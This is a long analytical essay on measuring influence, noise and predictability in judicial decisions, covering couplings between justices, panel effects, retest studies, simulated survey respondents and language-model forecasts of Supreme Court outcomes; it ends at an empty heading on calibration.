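In the Complexity Science Hub press statement *Advanced statistical analysis highlights the role of interaction between judges*, Lee calls the result "a smoking gun" for negotiation and influence. The paper is more cautious, and states that correlations from shared biases are hard to distinguish from those caused by interaction.

The caution seems right, because a case factor missing from the model can look exactly like a coupling. Suppose two justices never speak, but both care about an issue that comes up in half of the Court's cases. When it does, each justice votes for the party the issue favours 90% of the time, so they agree in 82% of those cases. They agree in half of the other cases, so their overall agreement is 66%, which gives a coupling of 0.33. If the analyst added the issue and which party it favoured to the model, the coupling would disappear.

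Lee and Cantwell's common pull can't account for this factor, because that pull moves all nine justices. A single leaning for each justice can't account for it either, because alliances like Byron White's change with the subject of the case.

A fairer test of influence would compare the full model with one that has no couplings but allows many kinds of case. Lee's study of 36 justices comes close to this with a ten-dimensional ideal-point model, in which the justices vote independently once their positions and the case are fixed. This model produced a similar variety of dissenting groups and a similarly slow decline in consensus, although Lee had to add the unanimous decisions separately. It needed more than 100,000 parameters, compared with fewer than 1,000 for the model with couplings, and fitted the agreement rates less well. The couplings therefore describe the votes far more simply,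 but that doesn't show that influence between the justices caused them.

Couplings can even appear between people who vote by tossing coins. *Sensitivity of collective outcomes identifies pivotal components* (Lee, Katz and colleagues, 2020) describes a group of seven in which six members vote at random and the seventh always joins the majority. The six have slightly negative couplings with one another. Each agrees with the seventh member about 66% of the time. In the model, this alone would make the six agree with one another more than half the time, and the negative couplings bring that rate back to 50%.

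Measures of influence based on couplings also depend on the question researchers ask. In the first Rehnquist Court study, Lee and colleagues estimated how far the majority would move if one justice signalled a slight preference. Kennedy and O'Connor had the most influence, and Stevens and Thomas the least. Lee, Katz and colleagues instead measured how sensitive the sizes of the majorities were to a change in one justice's behaviour. By this measure, Thomas ranked among the highest, along with Stephen Breyer and Rehnquist.

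### Absent justices and former courts

Measuring influence directly requires something that changes or removes one justice's vote for reasons unrelated to the case. In *Peer effects on the United States Supreme Court*, Holden, Keane and Lilley (2021) found two such sources of variation in 110,729 votes cast between 1946 and 2013.

Absences offer one way to test whether justices influence one another. In about a quarter of cases, fewer than nine justices voted because of illness, a vacancy or a conflict of interest, such as owning shares in a company involved. If justices influence one another, the rest should vote slightly more liberally when a conservative is missing than when a liberal is. Holden and colleagues found that they do. Replacing one justice with another who votes conservatively 10 percentage points more often makes each of the other eight about 1.4 percentage points more likely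 to vote conservatively, which adds 0.11 conservative votes per case among those eight.

This comparison would fail if justices chose to sit out particular kinds of case. Holden and colleagues tested whether the ideology of the absent justices predicted how the others voted. It shouldn't, since a justice who has stepped aside isn't supposed to discuss the case. The estimated effect was 0.03, with a standard error of 0.10, compared with 1.24 for the justices who took part. Justices absent from the same case were also no more alike in ideology than chance would suggest, apart from new appointees who had joined too late to hear it.

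The second source of variation is loyalty to a former court. Many justices once served on a federal appeals court, and those who served there only briefly are about 11 to 16 percentage points less likely to overturn its decisions. The effect fades with longer service and disappears after about ten years. A colleague who never sat on that court has no such reason to defer to it, so if the colleague's vote also shifts, the first justice's vote probably caused the change. On this basis, Holden and colleagues estimate that when one justice switches from a liberal to a conservative vote, each of the others becomes about 11 percentage points more likely to vote conservatively.

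This figure is less certain than the result from absences. Former judges of the court under review are a small part of the bench, so their loyalty only weakly predicts the average vote of all eight colleagues. The estimate also seems too large to apply to many votes at once. It implies that if all eight colleagues switched, the ninth justice's vote would change by about 88 points. In the October 2025 term, when the other eight agreed, the ninth joined them about 97% of the time. The total change from all causes of agreement, going from eight liberal colleagues to eight conservative ones, would therefore be about 93 points. Influence would have to explain nearly all of that, leaving almost nothing to be explained by the facts and law that all nine share.

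Influence can also change who wins. Holden and colleagues estimate that making one justice 10 percentage points more likely to vote conservatively raises the share of conservative outcomes by 3.6 points through the other justices' votes alone. They also predicted that replacing Ruth Bader Ginsburg with Amy Coney Barrett would lead the other justices to cast a combined 0.38 more conservative votes per case, assuming Barrett voted like Scalia.

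Neither method shows how the influence works. A justice might persuade colleagues, trade votes with them or make them reluctant to dissent. A justice's absence also changes whose vote is pivotal, and justices seem to vote more ideologically when their own vote decides the case, so some of the effect may not involve persuasion. The strength of the influence may also vary over time. Mindock and Waddell suggest that justices pay more attention to party when the parties are more evenly represented on the Court.

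### Randomly assigned panels

The federal appeals courts come closer to an experiment. They usually decide cases in panels of three, and the assignment of judges is effectively random within a given court and year, so each judge hears the same mix of cases, on average, with different colleagues. If a judge's votes vary with the colleagues on the panel, the judge's own attitudes and the facts of the cases can't easily explain the variation.

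In *Appealing to Large-Language-Model-as-Judge*, Sapiro-Gheiler and Kastellec (2026) used a language model to code about 440,000 published appeals decisions from 1892 to 2025. They call a vote aligned if a Democratic appointee votes for the liberal side or a Republican appointee for the conservative side. On panels with three appointees of the same party, 56.6% of votes were aligned. On mixed panels, the rate was 2.3 percentage points lower for the two judges from the same party and 4.8 points lower for the third. The language model's coding of a decision's direction matched human coders' only about 80% of the time, but correcting for its errors didn't change the overall conclusions.

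Panel effects appeared only after about 1960. Before then, appointees of both parties cast aligned votes about half the time, whoever their colleagues were. Working in threes therefore does not automatically produce panel effects among judges, at least when votes are measured by the modern left-right divide.

A judge can join a decision without being persuaded by it. When a panel's decision went against a judge's party, judges on single-party panels dissented about 2% of the time. Sapiro-Gheiler and Kastellec's estimates imply that judges outnumbered by the other party dissented about 5% of the time, so they still joined about 95% of these decisions. Some may have changed their minds, while others may have thought a dissent wasn't worth the trouble.

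Fischman (2015), in *Interpreting Circuit Court Voting Patterns*, favours an explanation based on a norm of consensus. Using 11 earlier studies and three new datasets, Fischman found that each colleague's vote made a judge about 40 percentage points more likely to vote the same way, in almost every type of case. If influence depended mainly on the quality of the arguments, we might expect it to vary more between areas of law.

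Fischman's account also explains nearly all of the apparent influence of colleagues' party, gender and race. Holden and colleagues cite a study in which having a woman on the panel strongly affected the other judges' votes only in sex discrimination cases. This could be because women bring relevant information, as some believe, but a general reluctance to disagree with colleagues would produce the same result if women vote differently from men mainly in those cases.

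The pressure may also come from outside the panel. *Deliberation and strategy on the United States Courts of Appeals* found that on ideologically mixed panels, judges in both the majority and the minority voted differently depending on how the whole circuit's preferences compared with the panel's. One possible reason is that the full court can rehear a case.

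## Measuring noise with repeated judgments

A voting record contains one vote per justice per case, so it can't show how often a justice would have voted differently on another day. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman told The Conversation that nobody can identify noise in a single judgment, only in a set of judgments. Isolating occasion noise requires the same person to judge the same case more than once.

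Suppose judge i sentences the offender in case j on occasion t. We can write the sentence as a sum:

sentence = m + cⱼ + aᵢ + bᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼₜ

Here m is the average sentence over all judges and cases, cⱼ is how much harsher than m the average sentence in case j is, and aᵢ is how much harsher than m judge i's average sentence is. The term bᵢⱼ is judge i's lasting reaction to case j, and eᵢⱼₜ is occasion noise. If every judge decides every case once, we can estimate m, c and a from the averages, but we can estimate only the sum of b and e for each judgment. Adding cases or judges won't separate them, because each new judgment has its own b and e.

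| Design | What the analyst can measure |
|---|---|
| Each judge decides different cases, assigned at random | a only |
| Every judge decides the same cases once | a, and the total of b and e |
| One judge decides the same cases twice | e for that judge |
| Every judge decides the same cases at least twice | a, b and e separately |

Anderson, Kling and Stith compared US federal judges whose cases were randomly assigned. The average sentences of two typical judges differed by about 17% (4.9 months) in 1986–87, before the federal sentencing guidelines, and by about 11% (3.9 months) in 1988–93.

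The Supreme Court has the second design, since nine justices each decide the same cases once. A study by Henrik Sigstad, summarised by BI Norwegian Business School (2026), uses panels in this way, covering more than 2,900 cases from five court systems, including the Supreme Court. Such data show how much judges disagree about identical facts, but not how much each judge's decisions would vary if they judged the same case again. Because the justices know one another's positions, their votes may differ less than nine independent judgments would.

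### Three kinds of noise

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021), in *Noise*, use "system noise" for all the variation between judgments of the same case. They divide it into level noise (differences in a), stable pattern noise (differences in b) and occasion noise (e). If each is a standard deviation, then

system noise² = level noise² + stable pattern noise² + occasion noise²

The word "noise" can mislead, because system noise can be very large even when every judge is perfectly predictable. A judge's general severity is a stable attitude, and stable pattern noise consists of lasting reactions to particular kinds of case. A forecaster who knew the judge well enough could predict both, leaving only occasion noise.

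In one example from the book, the average sentence over all judges and cases is 7.0 years, and one judge averages 5.0, which is 2.0 years lower. If judges differed only in general severity, we would expect this judge to give 1.7 years in a case where the average sentence is 3.7, but the judge gave 4. The extra 2.3 years come from either a lasting reaction to that kind of case or something about that day.

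### 208 judges and 16 offenders

The example comes from a survey carried out in late 1979 and reported in *Sentence Decisionmaking* (Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues, 1981). Interviewers visited 264 federal judges and showed each one 16 cards. Each card gave seven facts about an offender and an offence, such as whether the crime was bank robbery or fraud and whether the offender had a criminal record. For each card, the judge chose the sentence the offender should actually serve. In the main analysis of 208 judges, the average sentence was 84 months in prison.

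| Source of variation | Whether to imprison | Prison time | Supervised time | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differences between cases | 37% | 45% | 1% | 4% |
| Differences between judges' averages | 10% | 21% | 55% | 38% |
| Remainder | 53% | 34% | 44% | 58% |

For prison time, noise makes up 55% of the variance. Level noise accounts for 21 of those percentage points, and stable pattern noise and occasion noise together account for the other 34.

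The sums of squares in the original paper imply level noise of about 2.7 years, a remainder of 3.4 years and system noise of 4.3 years. *Noise* gives lower figures for the same study, with 2.4 years of level noise and 3.4 years of system noise, which leaves about 2.4 years for the remainder. The book's system noise figure is for the average case, and averaging over cases in this way gives less weight to those with the widest disagreement. That could explain some of the gap in system noise, but not the gap in level noise. Two randomly chosen judges would differ over the same offender by an average of 3.8 years on the book's figures and 4.9 years on the paper's.

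The decision to imprison is the closest of the four to a vote, and it has a large remainder. But that may not mean judges react more personally to this question than to the length of a sentence. Suppose a harsh judge imprisons the offender in both a moderate and a serious case, while a lenient judge does so only in the serious one. They differ only in general severity, but because the answer is yes or no, they disagree in one case and agree in the other, and part of the difference goes into the remainder. The form of the answer can matter in other ways too. In *Determinants of Shared and Idiosyncratic Contributions to Judgments of Faces*, yes-or-no answers produced more shared variance than ratings on a scale. The shares for sentence lengths therefore don't carry over to votes.

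Clancy and colleagues write that they probably understate the total disparity because they measured only disagreement between judges, not one judge's instability over time. But each answer already includes whatever was peculiar to that judge on that day, so the remainder includes some of this instability.

We can put a rough limit on how much of the remainder is occasion noise. Some judges were harder on bank robbers, relative to fraudsters, than their colleagues were, and others gave more weight to a criminal record. Habits like these, across six characteristics, account for 22.8 of the remainder's 34 percentage points. Some of that is chance, because fitting six habits to every judge would account for about 40% of the remainder even if it were completely random. After correcting for this, roughly 15 points come from real habits and 19 from everything else. Occasion noise that varies from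 card to card therefore has a standard deviation of at most about 2.6 years. Each judge answered all 16 cards in a single interview, so the limit doesn't cover a bad mood that lasted throughout, which would look like general severity.

Kahneman and colleagues argue more simply that if the whole remainder were occasion noise, a judge's sentences for the same offender on two different days would differ by about 2.8 years on average, which they find implausible. That seems reasonable, but it rests on their view of how judges behave, not on a measurement.

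A card with seven facts is also a poor substitute for a case file. In *Noise in Judicial Decision-Making*, Uhl and Pickett (2025) used a more realistic test, a Polish exam for early-career judges. The 232 candidates had six and a half hours to read the same court file of over 100 pages and write a sentencing judgment, and their careers depended on the result. According to the Cambridge Institute of Criminology, 54% chose a suspended prison sentence, 30% community service, 9% an unsuspended prison term and 5% a fine. The uncertainty about the type of sentence is therefore about 1.6 bits, and two randomly chosen candidates would agree on the type only 39% of the time. But because each candidate judged the case only once, the results can't show whether these differences come from general severity, reactions to this offender or chance influences on the day of the exam.

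### What retests find

A retest measures noise reliably only if people don't recognise the case. A teacher who rereads an essay a week later and sees the original grade is unlikely to give a very different grade. Many studies in one review asked experts to make the same judgment twice in a single session, and the experts tended to agree with themselves.

Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012), in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, avoided this problem. They had 72 examiners each compare 25 pairs of prints that they had already compared seven months earlier, without telling them. The examiners repeated 89.1% of their decisions that two prints came from the same finger and 90.1% of their decisions that they didn't. Most of the changes were to "inconclusive".

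The changes between repeated judgments were concentrated in particular pairs of prints, and many seem to have come from forcing borderline evidence into categories. If justices are similar in this respect, occasion noise would rarely change a vote in a one-sided case but could matter a lot when a justice's ideal point is close to the case's cut point.

Examiners repeated their errors much less often than their decisions in general. They repeated none of the four false matches that the researchers retested, and 30% of the false exclusions, where they had decided that prints from the same finger came from different ones. These examiners had wrongly excluded about 9% of matching prints in the original test. If every examiner had been equally likely to make this error on every matching pair, only about 9% of the false exclusions should have recurred, so some prints or examiners were probably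 more prone to error.

Kahneman and colleagues report that experts at a major US wine competition gave a wine the same score twice only 18% of the time. They also describe experiments by Alexander Todorov's group at Princeton, in which people rated computer-generated faces twice, a week apart. Differences between the faces explained only 18% of the variance in trustworthiness ratings. Stable pattern noise made up the largest part of the rest, followed by level noise and occasion noise. Stable pattern noise was also the largest component when people rated how severely to punish the defendants in ten personal injury cases.

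Kahneman and colleagues tentatively conclude that stable pattern noise is generally the largest of the three kinds of noise. They consider a study of bail decisions the strongest evidence. Researchers built a statistical model of each of 173 judges and applied all the models to 141,833 cases. Stable pattern noise accounted for 26% of the variance in the simulated decisions and level noise for 7%. But the models leave out occasion noise, so the study can't show that stable pattern noise is larger than occasion noise.

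Inconsistency is sometimes larger than stable personal taste, as it was for two kinds of ratings in *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*. People's ratings of how dominant a face looked had a correlation of 0.62 with their own second ratings and 0.37 with other people's. Correlations don't measure level noise. Of the remaining variance, about 37% was shared, 25% was stable personal taste and 38% was inconsistency. For ratings of gender, the shares were 79%, 8% and 13%.

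In guesses about facts, by contrast, occasion noise seems to be a small share of the total. Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people questions such as what share of the world's airports are in the United States, and later asked them again without warning. Averaging a person's two guesses improved accuracy about a tenth as much as averaging one guess with someone else's. Averaging one person's guesses reduces only occasion noise, while averaging across people reduces all three kinds, so occasion noise would be about a tenth of the total. The true share may be higher, since anyone who remembered their first guess probably stayed close to it.

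Occasion noise therefore varies greatly with the task. None of these retests involved appellate judges deciding real cases, so they don't measure occasion noise on the Supreme Court.

### Retest agreement is not a ceiling

If someone picks A 90% of the time, a forecaster who always guesses A will be right 90% of the time. But if each answer is independent, the person will agree with their own earlier answer only 82% of the time. Random guesses that match a committee member's 90/10 voting record get the same score. The earlier answer predicts less accurately than the constant guess because it also contains occasion noise.

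With several options, the chance of repeating an answer is the sum of the squared probabilities, Σpₖ². The best possible accuracy is the probability of the most likely option, p_max. Each pₖ is at most p_max, so Σpₖ² can't exceed p_max. It also can't be less than p_max², because that is one of the terms in the sum. Both limits survive averaging over many questions, so if A is the overall retest agreement,

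A ≤ best possible accuracy ≤ √A

With only two options, the upper limit is slightly lower, at (1 + √(2A − 1))/2. If retest agreement is 82%, the best possible accuracy is between 82% and 90%. It reaches 90% if the odds between the two options are 90/10 on every question, and falls to 82% if the person is certain about 64% of the questions and tosses a coin for the rest.

These limits assume that the person has neither remembered the first answer nor changed their mind. Memory raises the agreement between the two answers, especially when the tests are close together. A real change of attitude lowers it, and is more likely when the gap is long.

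### Do unstable answers mean that people have no attitudes?

Political scientists have argued since the 1960s about what low retest agreement means. *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (Philip Converse, 1964) compared answers from the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On typical policy questions, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side two years later, compared with the 10 expected by chance. Converse concluded that many people had no real attitude on these issues. On a question about leaving housing and electric power to private business, the answers fitted a model in which a small group had fixed views and everyone else answered at random.

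But the same agreement could come from people who all have an attitude and express it unreliably. These two imaginary populations both have 65% agreement:

| | 30% have fixed views, 70% toss a coin | Everyone gives their preferred answer 77% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Same side in two interviews | 65% | 65% |
| Same side in all three | 47.5% | 47.5% |
| Same side in all four | 39% | 36% |
| Best possible accuracy | 65% | 77% |

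Three interviews aren't enough to distinguish the two by this measure, and a fourth would help only a little. The comparison is even harder if people's attitudes also change between interviews.

Christopher Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, argued that people's answers changed between interviews mostly because of the questions. One way to correct for unreliable answers is to compare correlations across three interviews. Under simple assumptions, the reliability of an answer is r₁₂ × r₂₃ / r₁₃, where r₁₂ is the correlation between answers in the first and second interviews, and so on. Real change makes the first and third interviews less alike than neighbouring ones, while random error affects all three correlations equally. After correcting for error, Achen found that the underlying attitudes were very stable.

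High corrected stability doesn't refute Converse, though. In the coin-tossing population above, all three correlations are 0.3, so the formula gives a reliability of 0.3 and perfectly stable attitudes, even though 70% of the people have no attitude. Achen's other finding is better evidence against Converse. If unstable answers came from people without attitudes, they should be much more common among people with little education or interest in politics, but Achen found only a weak relationship.

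Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder (2008), in *The Strength of Issues*, reduced measurement error by averaging many questions on the same broad subject. Suppose ten questions depend on one attitude, and answers to each one correlate at 0.3 from one interview to the next. If the errors are independent, the ten-question averages correlate at 0.81. In real surveys, the averages became steadily more stable as the researchers added questions, and could be almost as stable as party identification.

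This is good evidence that people have broad attitudes, for example towards government involvement in the economy, but weaker evidence that they have an attitude to each policy. Someone could lean left on economic questions in general and still answer almost at random about housing. Similarly, newspaper editorials predict a justice's overall voting record very well but individual votes poorly.

Later panel studies have not settled the dispute. Sean Freeder, Gabriel Lenz and Shad Turney (2019) found that people had stable views mainly when they knew which positions go together ideologically and agreed with their own party. They estimated that only 20% to 40% of Americans have stable views on many policy issues. Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey (2020) found that on most questions in the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, people's answers mostly fluctuated around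 a settled position instead of changing permanently. The two findings are compatible because a person's answers can fluctuate around one position for years and each still be hard to predict.

### Stable preferences and noisy choices

Economists have a similar dispute about preferences. When people choose between a safer and a riskier lottery, they tend to pick the safer one more often than their own valuations of the two suggest. Some researchers concluded that people have no stable preferences and construct new ones each time. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) shows that stable preferences can produce the same inconsistency if choices and valuations contain different amounts of noise.

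For example, suppose a lottery is worth $13 to someone who can have $14 for certain instead. Their noise is normally distributed, with a standard deviation of $4 when they choose and $1 when they state a value. They will choose the $14 about 60% of the time, but value the lottery below $14 about 84% of the time. If the noise is symmetric, stable preferences require only that both percentages be on the same side of 50%.

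Even that need not hold for a group. Suppose half the people prefer the safe option, choosing it 90% of the time and valuing it higher 60% of the time. The other half prefer the risky option, choosing the safe one 40% of the time and valuing it higher 10% of the time. Overall, the group chooses the safe option 65% of the time but values it higher only 35% of the time, although everyone has stable preferences.

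O'Donoghue and colleagues worked out which combinations are possible under various assumptions and compared them with two sets of experiments. Even under the strictest assumptions, only 20% of 323 earlier experiments and 12% of 424 recent ones were statistically incompatible with stable preferences.

Tests on group percentages detect little, so this doesn't mean that preferences are stable. The recent experiments recorded both choices and valuations from the same people. When the researchers took into account which choices and valuations came from the same person, they rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 groups of data. Choices appeared more cautious than valuations in about half of the groups and less cautious in the other half. This more powerful test also assumes that preferences and noise are independent and normally distributed, so some of the rejections may have occurred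 because those assumptions were wrong.

### Simulated respondents

Retests also provide a benchmark for language models that imitate particular people. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) used an AI interviewer to interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The participants also answered surveys and played economic games for money, then repeated both two weeks later. In the first version of the study, simulations built from the interviews matched people's survey answers 85% as well as the people matched their own earlier answers.

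A 2026 revision uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and compares several sources of information. When participants answered 150 questions from the General Social Survey again two weeks later, they gave the same answer 79.5% of the time.

| Method of prediction | Accuracy | Accuracy divided by retest agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Always guess the most common answer | 59.3% | 75% |
| Simulation from demographics | 60.4% | 76% |
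| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Simulation from the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| Smaller model trained on other participants' answers, with the same information | 75.2% | 95% |

The last column makes weak methods look good, since guessing the most common answer scores 75% with no information about the individual. On a scale where that guess scores 0% and the retest figure scores 100%, simulations based on demographics score about 5%, those based on interviews 50%, and those based on interviews and surveys 67%.

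A simulation that captured people's stable attitudes well enough could also predict their answers better than their own earlier answers do. By the inequality above, when retest agreement is 79.5%, the best possible accuracy is between 79.5% and 89%.

Accurate simulations can still misrepresent people's attitudes. The average correlation between attitudes and ideology was 0.26 among the real participants, 0.57 in simulations from demographics, and 0.38 in simulations from interviews and surveys. A researcher who studied only the simulations would think that people's attitudes follow their ideology much more closely than they do. Simulations from demographics also agreed more with a simulation of no particular person (75%) than with the person they represented (61%). When interviews and surveys were added, the simulations agreed more with the person they represented (73%) than with the simulation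 of no particular person (64%).

In the economic games, by contrast, people's choices were very consistent, with a correlation of 0.90 between the two sessions. Yet none of the prompted simulations, including those given interviews or surveys, had a clearly smaller average error than predicting the sample mean for everyone. These choices would look like noise to a forecaster who had only the transcripts, even though most of the variation between people persisted two weeks later.

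## Forecasting group decisions before they are made

Researchers can't have the justices decide the same case twice, but they can record forecasts and check them against the decisions. The accuracy of those forecasts gives some idea of how predictable the Court is. If a method correctly predicts the winner in 75% of new cases, then, luck aside, the best possible method using the same information must be at least that accurate. The block model's 83% doesn't set a minimum of this kind, because the model relies on the other eight justices' votes.

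### What makes a test fair

A forecaster should use only information that exists at the time of the forecast, but researchers can break this rule without noticing. Stiglitz (2026), in *The Predictable Court*, points out that earlier models used the date of the decision, which is unknown when oral argument ends. That date can indicate whether the justices disagreed, because they may take longer when they do.

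Forecasters also need to publish their predictions before the decision. Neal Katyal, who argued against President Trump's tariffs at the Supreme Court in November 2025, said after winning that the legal AI tool Harvey had predicted how Chief Justice Roberts could rule for Katyal's side. LexBlog questioned what Harvey had predicted, because readers couldn't see its full output.

The test cases should come from a later term than the cases used to build the model. Some researchers instead pick the test cases at random. Cases from the same term then end up in both sets, so the model's predictions can draw on how the Court behaved that year, which a real forecaster couldn't know in advance.

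Accuracy also means little without a baseline. By Stiglitz's count, the Court reversed the lower court in 41 of 56 cases (73%) in the October 2024 term, and 65% of the individual votes were for reversal. A forecaster who always predicted a win for the petitioner would have been right at those same rates.

A forecast of the justices' votes should also beat a simple prediction of the usual split, with the six Republican appointees on one side and the three Democratic appointees on the other. In the 25 unanimous and 13 party-line decisions of the October 2025 term, someone who predicted this split every time, knowing only which side the six would take, would have got about 78% of the votes right. They would still have wrongly predicted dissents in all 25 unanimous cases.

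Forecasts stated as probabilities also need to be tested for calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if the outcomes they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the outcome happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the outcome happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, while always saying 50% scores 0.25.

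### Experts, crowds and early models

The best-known contest between experts and a model covered the term that began in October 2002. Theodore Ruger and colleagues (2004) gave their model six facts about each case: which appeals court it came from, the issue, the types of petitioner and respondent, whether the lower court's ruling was liberal or conservative, and whether the petitioner made a constitutional claim. They compared the model with 71 law professors and 12 appellate lawyers, who predicted cases in their own fields before oral argument.

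The model and the experts predicted individual votes about equally well, at 67% and 68%. But the model correctly predicted the winner in 75% of cases, compared with 59% for the experts. Part of this gap comes from scoring each expert separately. When Ruger and colleagues used the majority forecast of the experts on each case, the experts' accuracy rose to 66%.

Daniel Katz, Michael Bommarito and Josh Blackman (2017) studied a much longer period. They predicted each term from earlier ones using a random forest, which combines the predictions of many classification trees. According to Digital Trends' *Machine learning algorithm can accurately predict Supreme Court outcomes*, the model correctly predicted 70.2% of 28,000 decisions and 71.9% of 240,000 votes between 1816 and 2015.

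Those figures are weaker evidence that the Court is predictable than they have been made to sound, because always choosing the petitioner does about as well on recent courts. The Washington Examiner's *Sonia Sotomayor says AI foreseeing Supreme Court rulings 'shows we're way too predictable'* cites them alongside the justice's worry that her colleagues may not be opening their minds to new ideas. When Stiglitz reran the Katz method on the October 2024 term, it predicted the winner in 75% of cases, and in 73% when it used only what was known at oral argument. Always choosing the petitioner would also have been right in 73% of cases.

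Crowds have usually done better. In 2009, Blackman launched FantasySCOTUS, a free online league for predicting the Court's decisions. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Justice Alito* (2026), Blackman recalls that the best players predicted up to 85% of cases correctly, against about 70% for an algorithm Blackman built with colleagues. Coding each case for the algorithm eventually took more time than it was worth.

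The Volokh Conspiracy's *Congratulations to Brady Kelly* reports that the crowd's accuracy was 81%, 75% and 83% in the three terms from October 2021. Its *Congratulations To Kirill Muzyka, Chief Justice of FantasySCOTUS for OT 2024* (2025) reports a fall to 76% in the October 2024 term. Each term has fewer than 60 cases, so chance alone could easily produce swings this large.

The crowd also has more information than most models, because FantasySCOTUS accepts predictions until the Court releases its decision, which may be months after the argument. This makes the top individual scores hard to interpret. Kirill Muzyka won the October 2024 contest with 4,840 of 4,950 possible points. At ten points per correct vote, that means Muzyka predicted 98% of the votes correctly.

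### A language model trained on earlier terms

Stiglitz's Experience Model is the most detailed recent attempt to forecast more accurately than the crowd. The data cover about 1,000 decisions and 9,000 votes from the terms that began in 2010 through 2024. For each case, Stiglitz tried to collect the lower court's decision, the briefs and the transcript of oral argument. Language models then condensed these documents into a structured summary that included the issue, the likely consequences of choosing one legal rule over another, and how often each justice questioned or interrupted each side.

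Stiglitz used these summaries to fine-tune (train further) Llama 3.1, an open-weight language model with 70 billion parameters, to estimate the probability that a particular justice would vote to reverse. Stiglitz trained the model on cases through the end of the October 2023 term and tested it on cases from the next term. The model received no news commentary and no information from after the argument.

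Llama 3.1 came out in July 2024, before the test term began, so its training data can't have included the decisions. The language models that wrote the summaries may have been newer, and if their training data included the outcomes, the summaries could contain hints of them. A large leak seems unlikely, though, because a version of the model trained without the oral argument data got only 70% of votes right and predicted the winner slightly less often than always predicting reversal would.

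| Forecaster | Terms tested | Votes right | Winners right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience Model | 2024 | 74% | 82% |
| FantasySCOTUS crowd | 2024 | about 80% | 76% |
| Katz method, using only what was known at argument | 2024 | 68% | 73% |
| Ruger method, slightly simplified | 2024 | 68% | 72% |
| Always predict reversal | 2024 | 65% | 73% |
| Ruger's experts | 2002 | 68% | 59% |
| Ruger's model | 2002 | 67% | 75% |

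The model predicts each vote separately, so Stiglitz had to combine nine probabilities into one for the case. The result depends on how closely the votes are linked. If each justice has a 60% chance of voting to reverse, the Court will reverse 73% of the time if they vote independently, but only 60% of the time if they always vote together. Stiglitz simulated each case 10,000 times with a random influence shared by all nine justices, and set the strength of that influence using cases outside the test term.

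### How much 56 cases can show

The model correctly predicted the winner in 46 of 56 cases. If we treat the cases as independent draws, the 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy runs from about 70% to 90%. The crowd got 42 of 55 right, which gives an interval of 64% to 86%.

The model and the crowd are even closer on the cases they share. Stiglitz breaks down 54 of those cases by the size of the majority, and the figures imply that the model got 44 right and the crowd 42. A difference of two cases is too small to show that the model is better. If the true gap were six percentage points, researchers would need about 700 cases per forecaster, or roughly 12 terms, to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Scoring both on the same cases would reduce that number, but the Court's membership might well change before researchers had enough.

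The model's advantage over always predicting reversal, 82% against 73%, is also uncertain because it rests on only nine cases. In those cases the model predicted that the Court would affirm, and it was right in seven. Coin tosses would get seven or more of the nine right 9% of the time.

The 501 individual votes contain far less information than 501 independent decisions would, because the justices often vote together and a single misread case can produce nine errors at once.

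The same caution applies to differences between justices and subjects. The model correctly predicted 86% of Sotomayor's and Jackson's votes, 77% of Roberts's, 70% of Thomas's and 67% of Alito's. The most ideological justices were therefore not always the easiest to predict. In *Thompson v. United States*, for example, the model predicted that Alito and Thomas would uphold a conviction for making false statements. Both voted to reverse it because the statute covered only false statements, not ones that were misleading but not false. Stiglitz suggests that the model may have given too much weight to their usual scepticism of criminal defendants and too little to their textualism.

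Criminal procedure was the hardest subject to predict, with six of ten winners forecast correctly, compared with 40 of 46 in all other subjects. Stiglitz suggests that the law in this area may leave more to judges' discretion. Another possibility is that defendants facing prison pursue weaker or more unusual claims than other litigants do. The gap could also be due to chance. One at least this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time for a subject picked in advance, and Stiglitz singled out criminal procedure after seeing the results.

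A controversial case can be easier to predict than an obscure one. The model was right in 90% of the cases decided in June, when the Court tends to release its most controversial decisions, compared with 67% of those decided from March to May. Many of the controversial decisions split along familiar lines. The model got 86% of votes right in 6–3 cases, its best result for any margin, but only 66% in 7–2 cases. Muzyka also found technical cases about statutes harder to predict than prominent constitutional ones, because the justices often come to them without firm views.

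### From votes to winners

A forecast of the winner can be more accurate than the vote forecasts behind it, because mistakes about individual justices partly cancel out. Suppose all nine justices will vote the same way, and a forecaster predicts each vote independently with 74% accuracy. The forecaster will name the right winner if at least five predictions are right, and the chance of this is

Σ (k = 5 to 9) C(9, k) × 0.74ᵏ × 0.26⁹⁻ᵏ = 94%

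The model's overall score of 82% is no evidence that its errors cluster within cases, even though it is below 94%. Independent errors would give 94% only if every decision were unanimous. In a divided case, a wrong prediction about a dissenter adds a predicted vote to the winning side, while a wrong prediction about a member of the majority takes one away. With the same 74% accuracy on every vote, the chance of naming the winner falls to 82% in a 7–2 case, 72% in a 6–3 case and 58% in a 5–4 case. Averaged over the margins of the October 2024 term, the chance is about 82%, which matches the model's score.

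The unanimous cases provide a better test. The model got 75% of the votes in them right, and independent errors at that rate would produce about one wrong winner in 23 cases. Stiglitz's accuracy table implies three wrong winners, while the text lists five, all cases where the model predicted reversal but the Court unanimously affirmed. Chance could fairly easily produce three, but would be very unlikely to produce five. It would make sense for the errors to cluster, because when the documents contain few clues, the model defaults to predicting reversal, the Court's usual decision, for most of the justices at once.

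The crowd predicted votes better than the model but winners worse, which is possible because the two are separate predictions. Judging by the margins, guessing that all nine justices would vote for the model's predicted winner in each case would have got about 72% of votes right, compared with the model's actual 74%. Doing the same with the crowd's predicted winners would have got about 70% right, compared with the crowd's actual 80%. The crowd therefore seems to have been much better at predicting which justices would dissent, while information about individual justices improved the model's vote predictions only slightly.

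### Was the model well calibrated?

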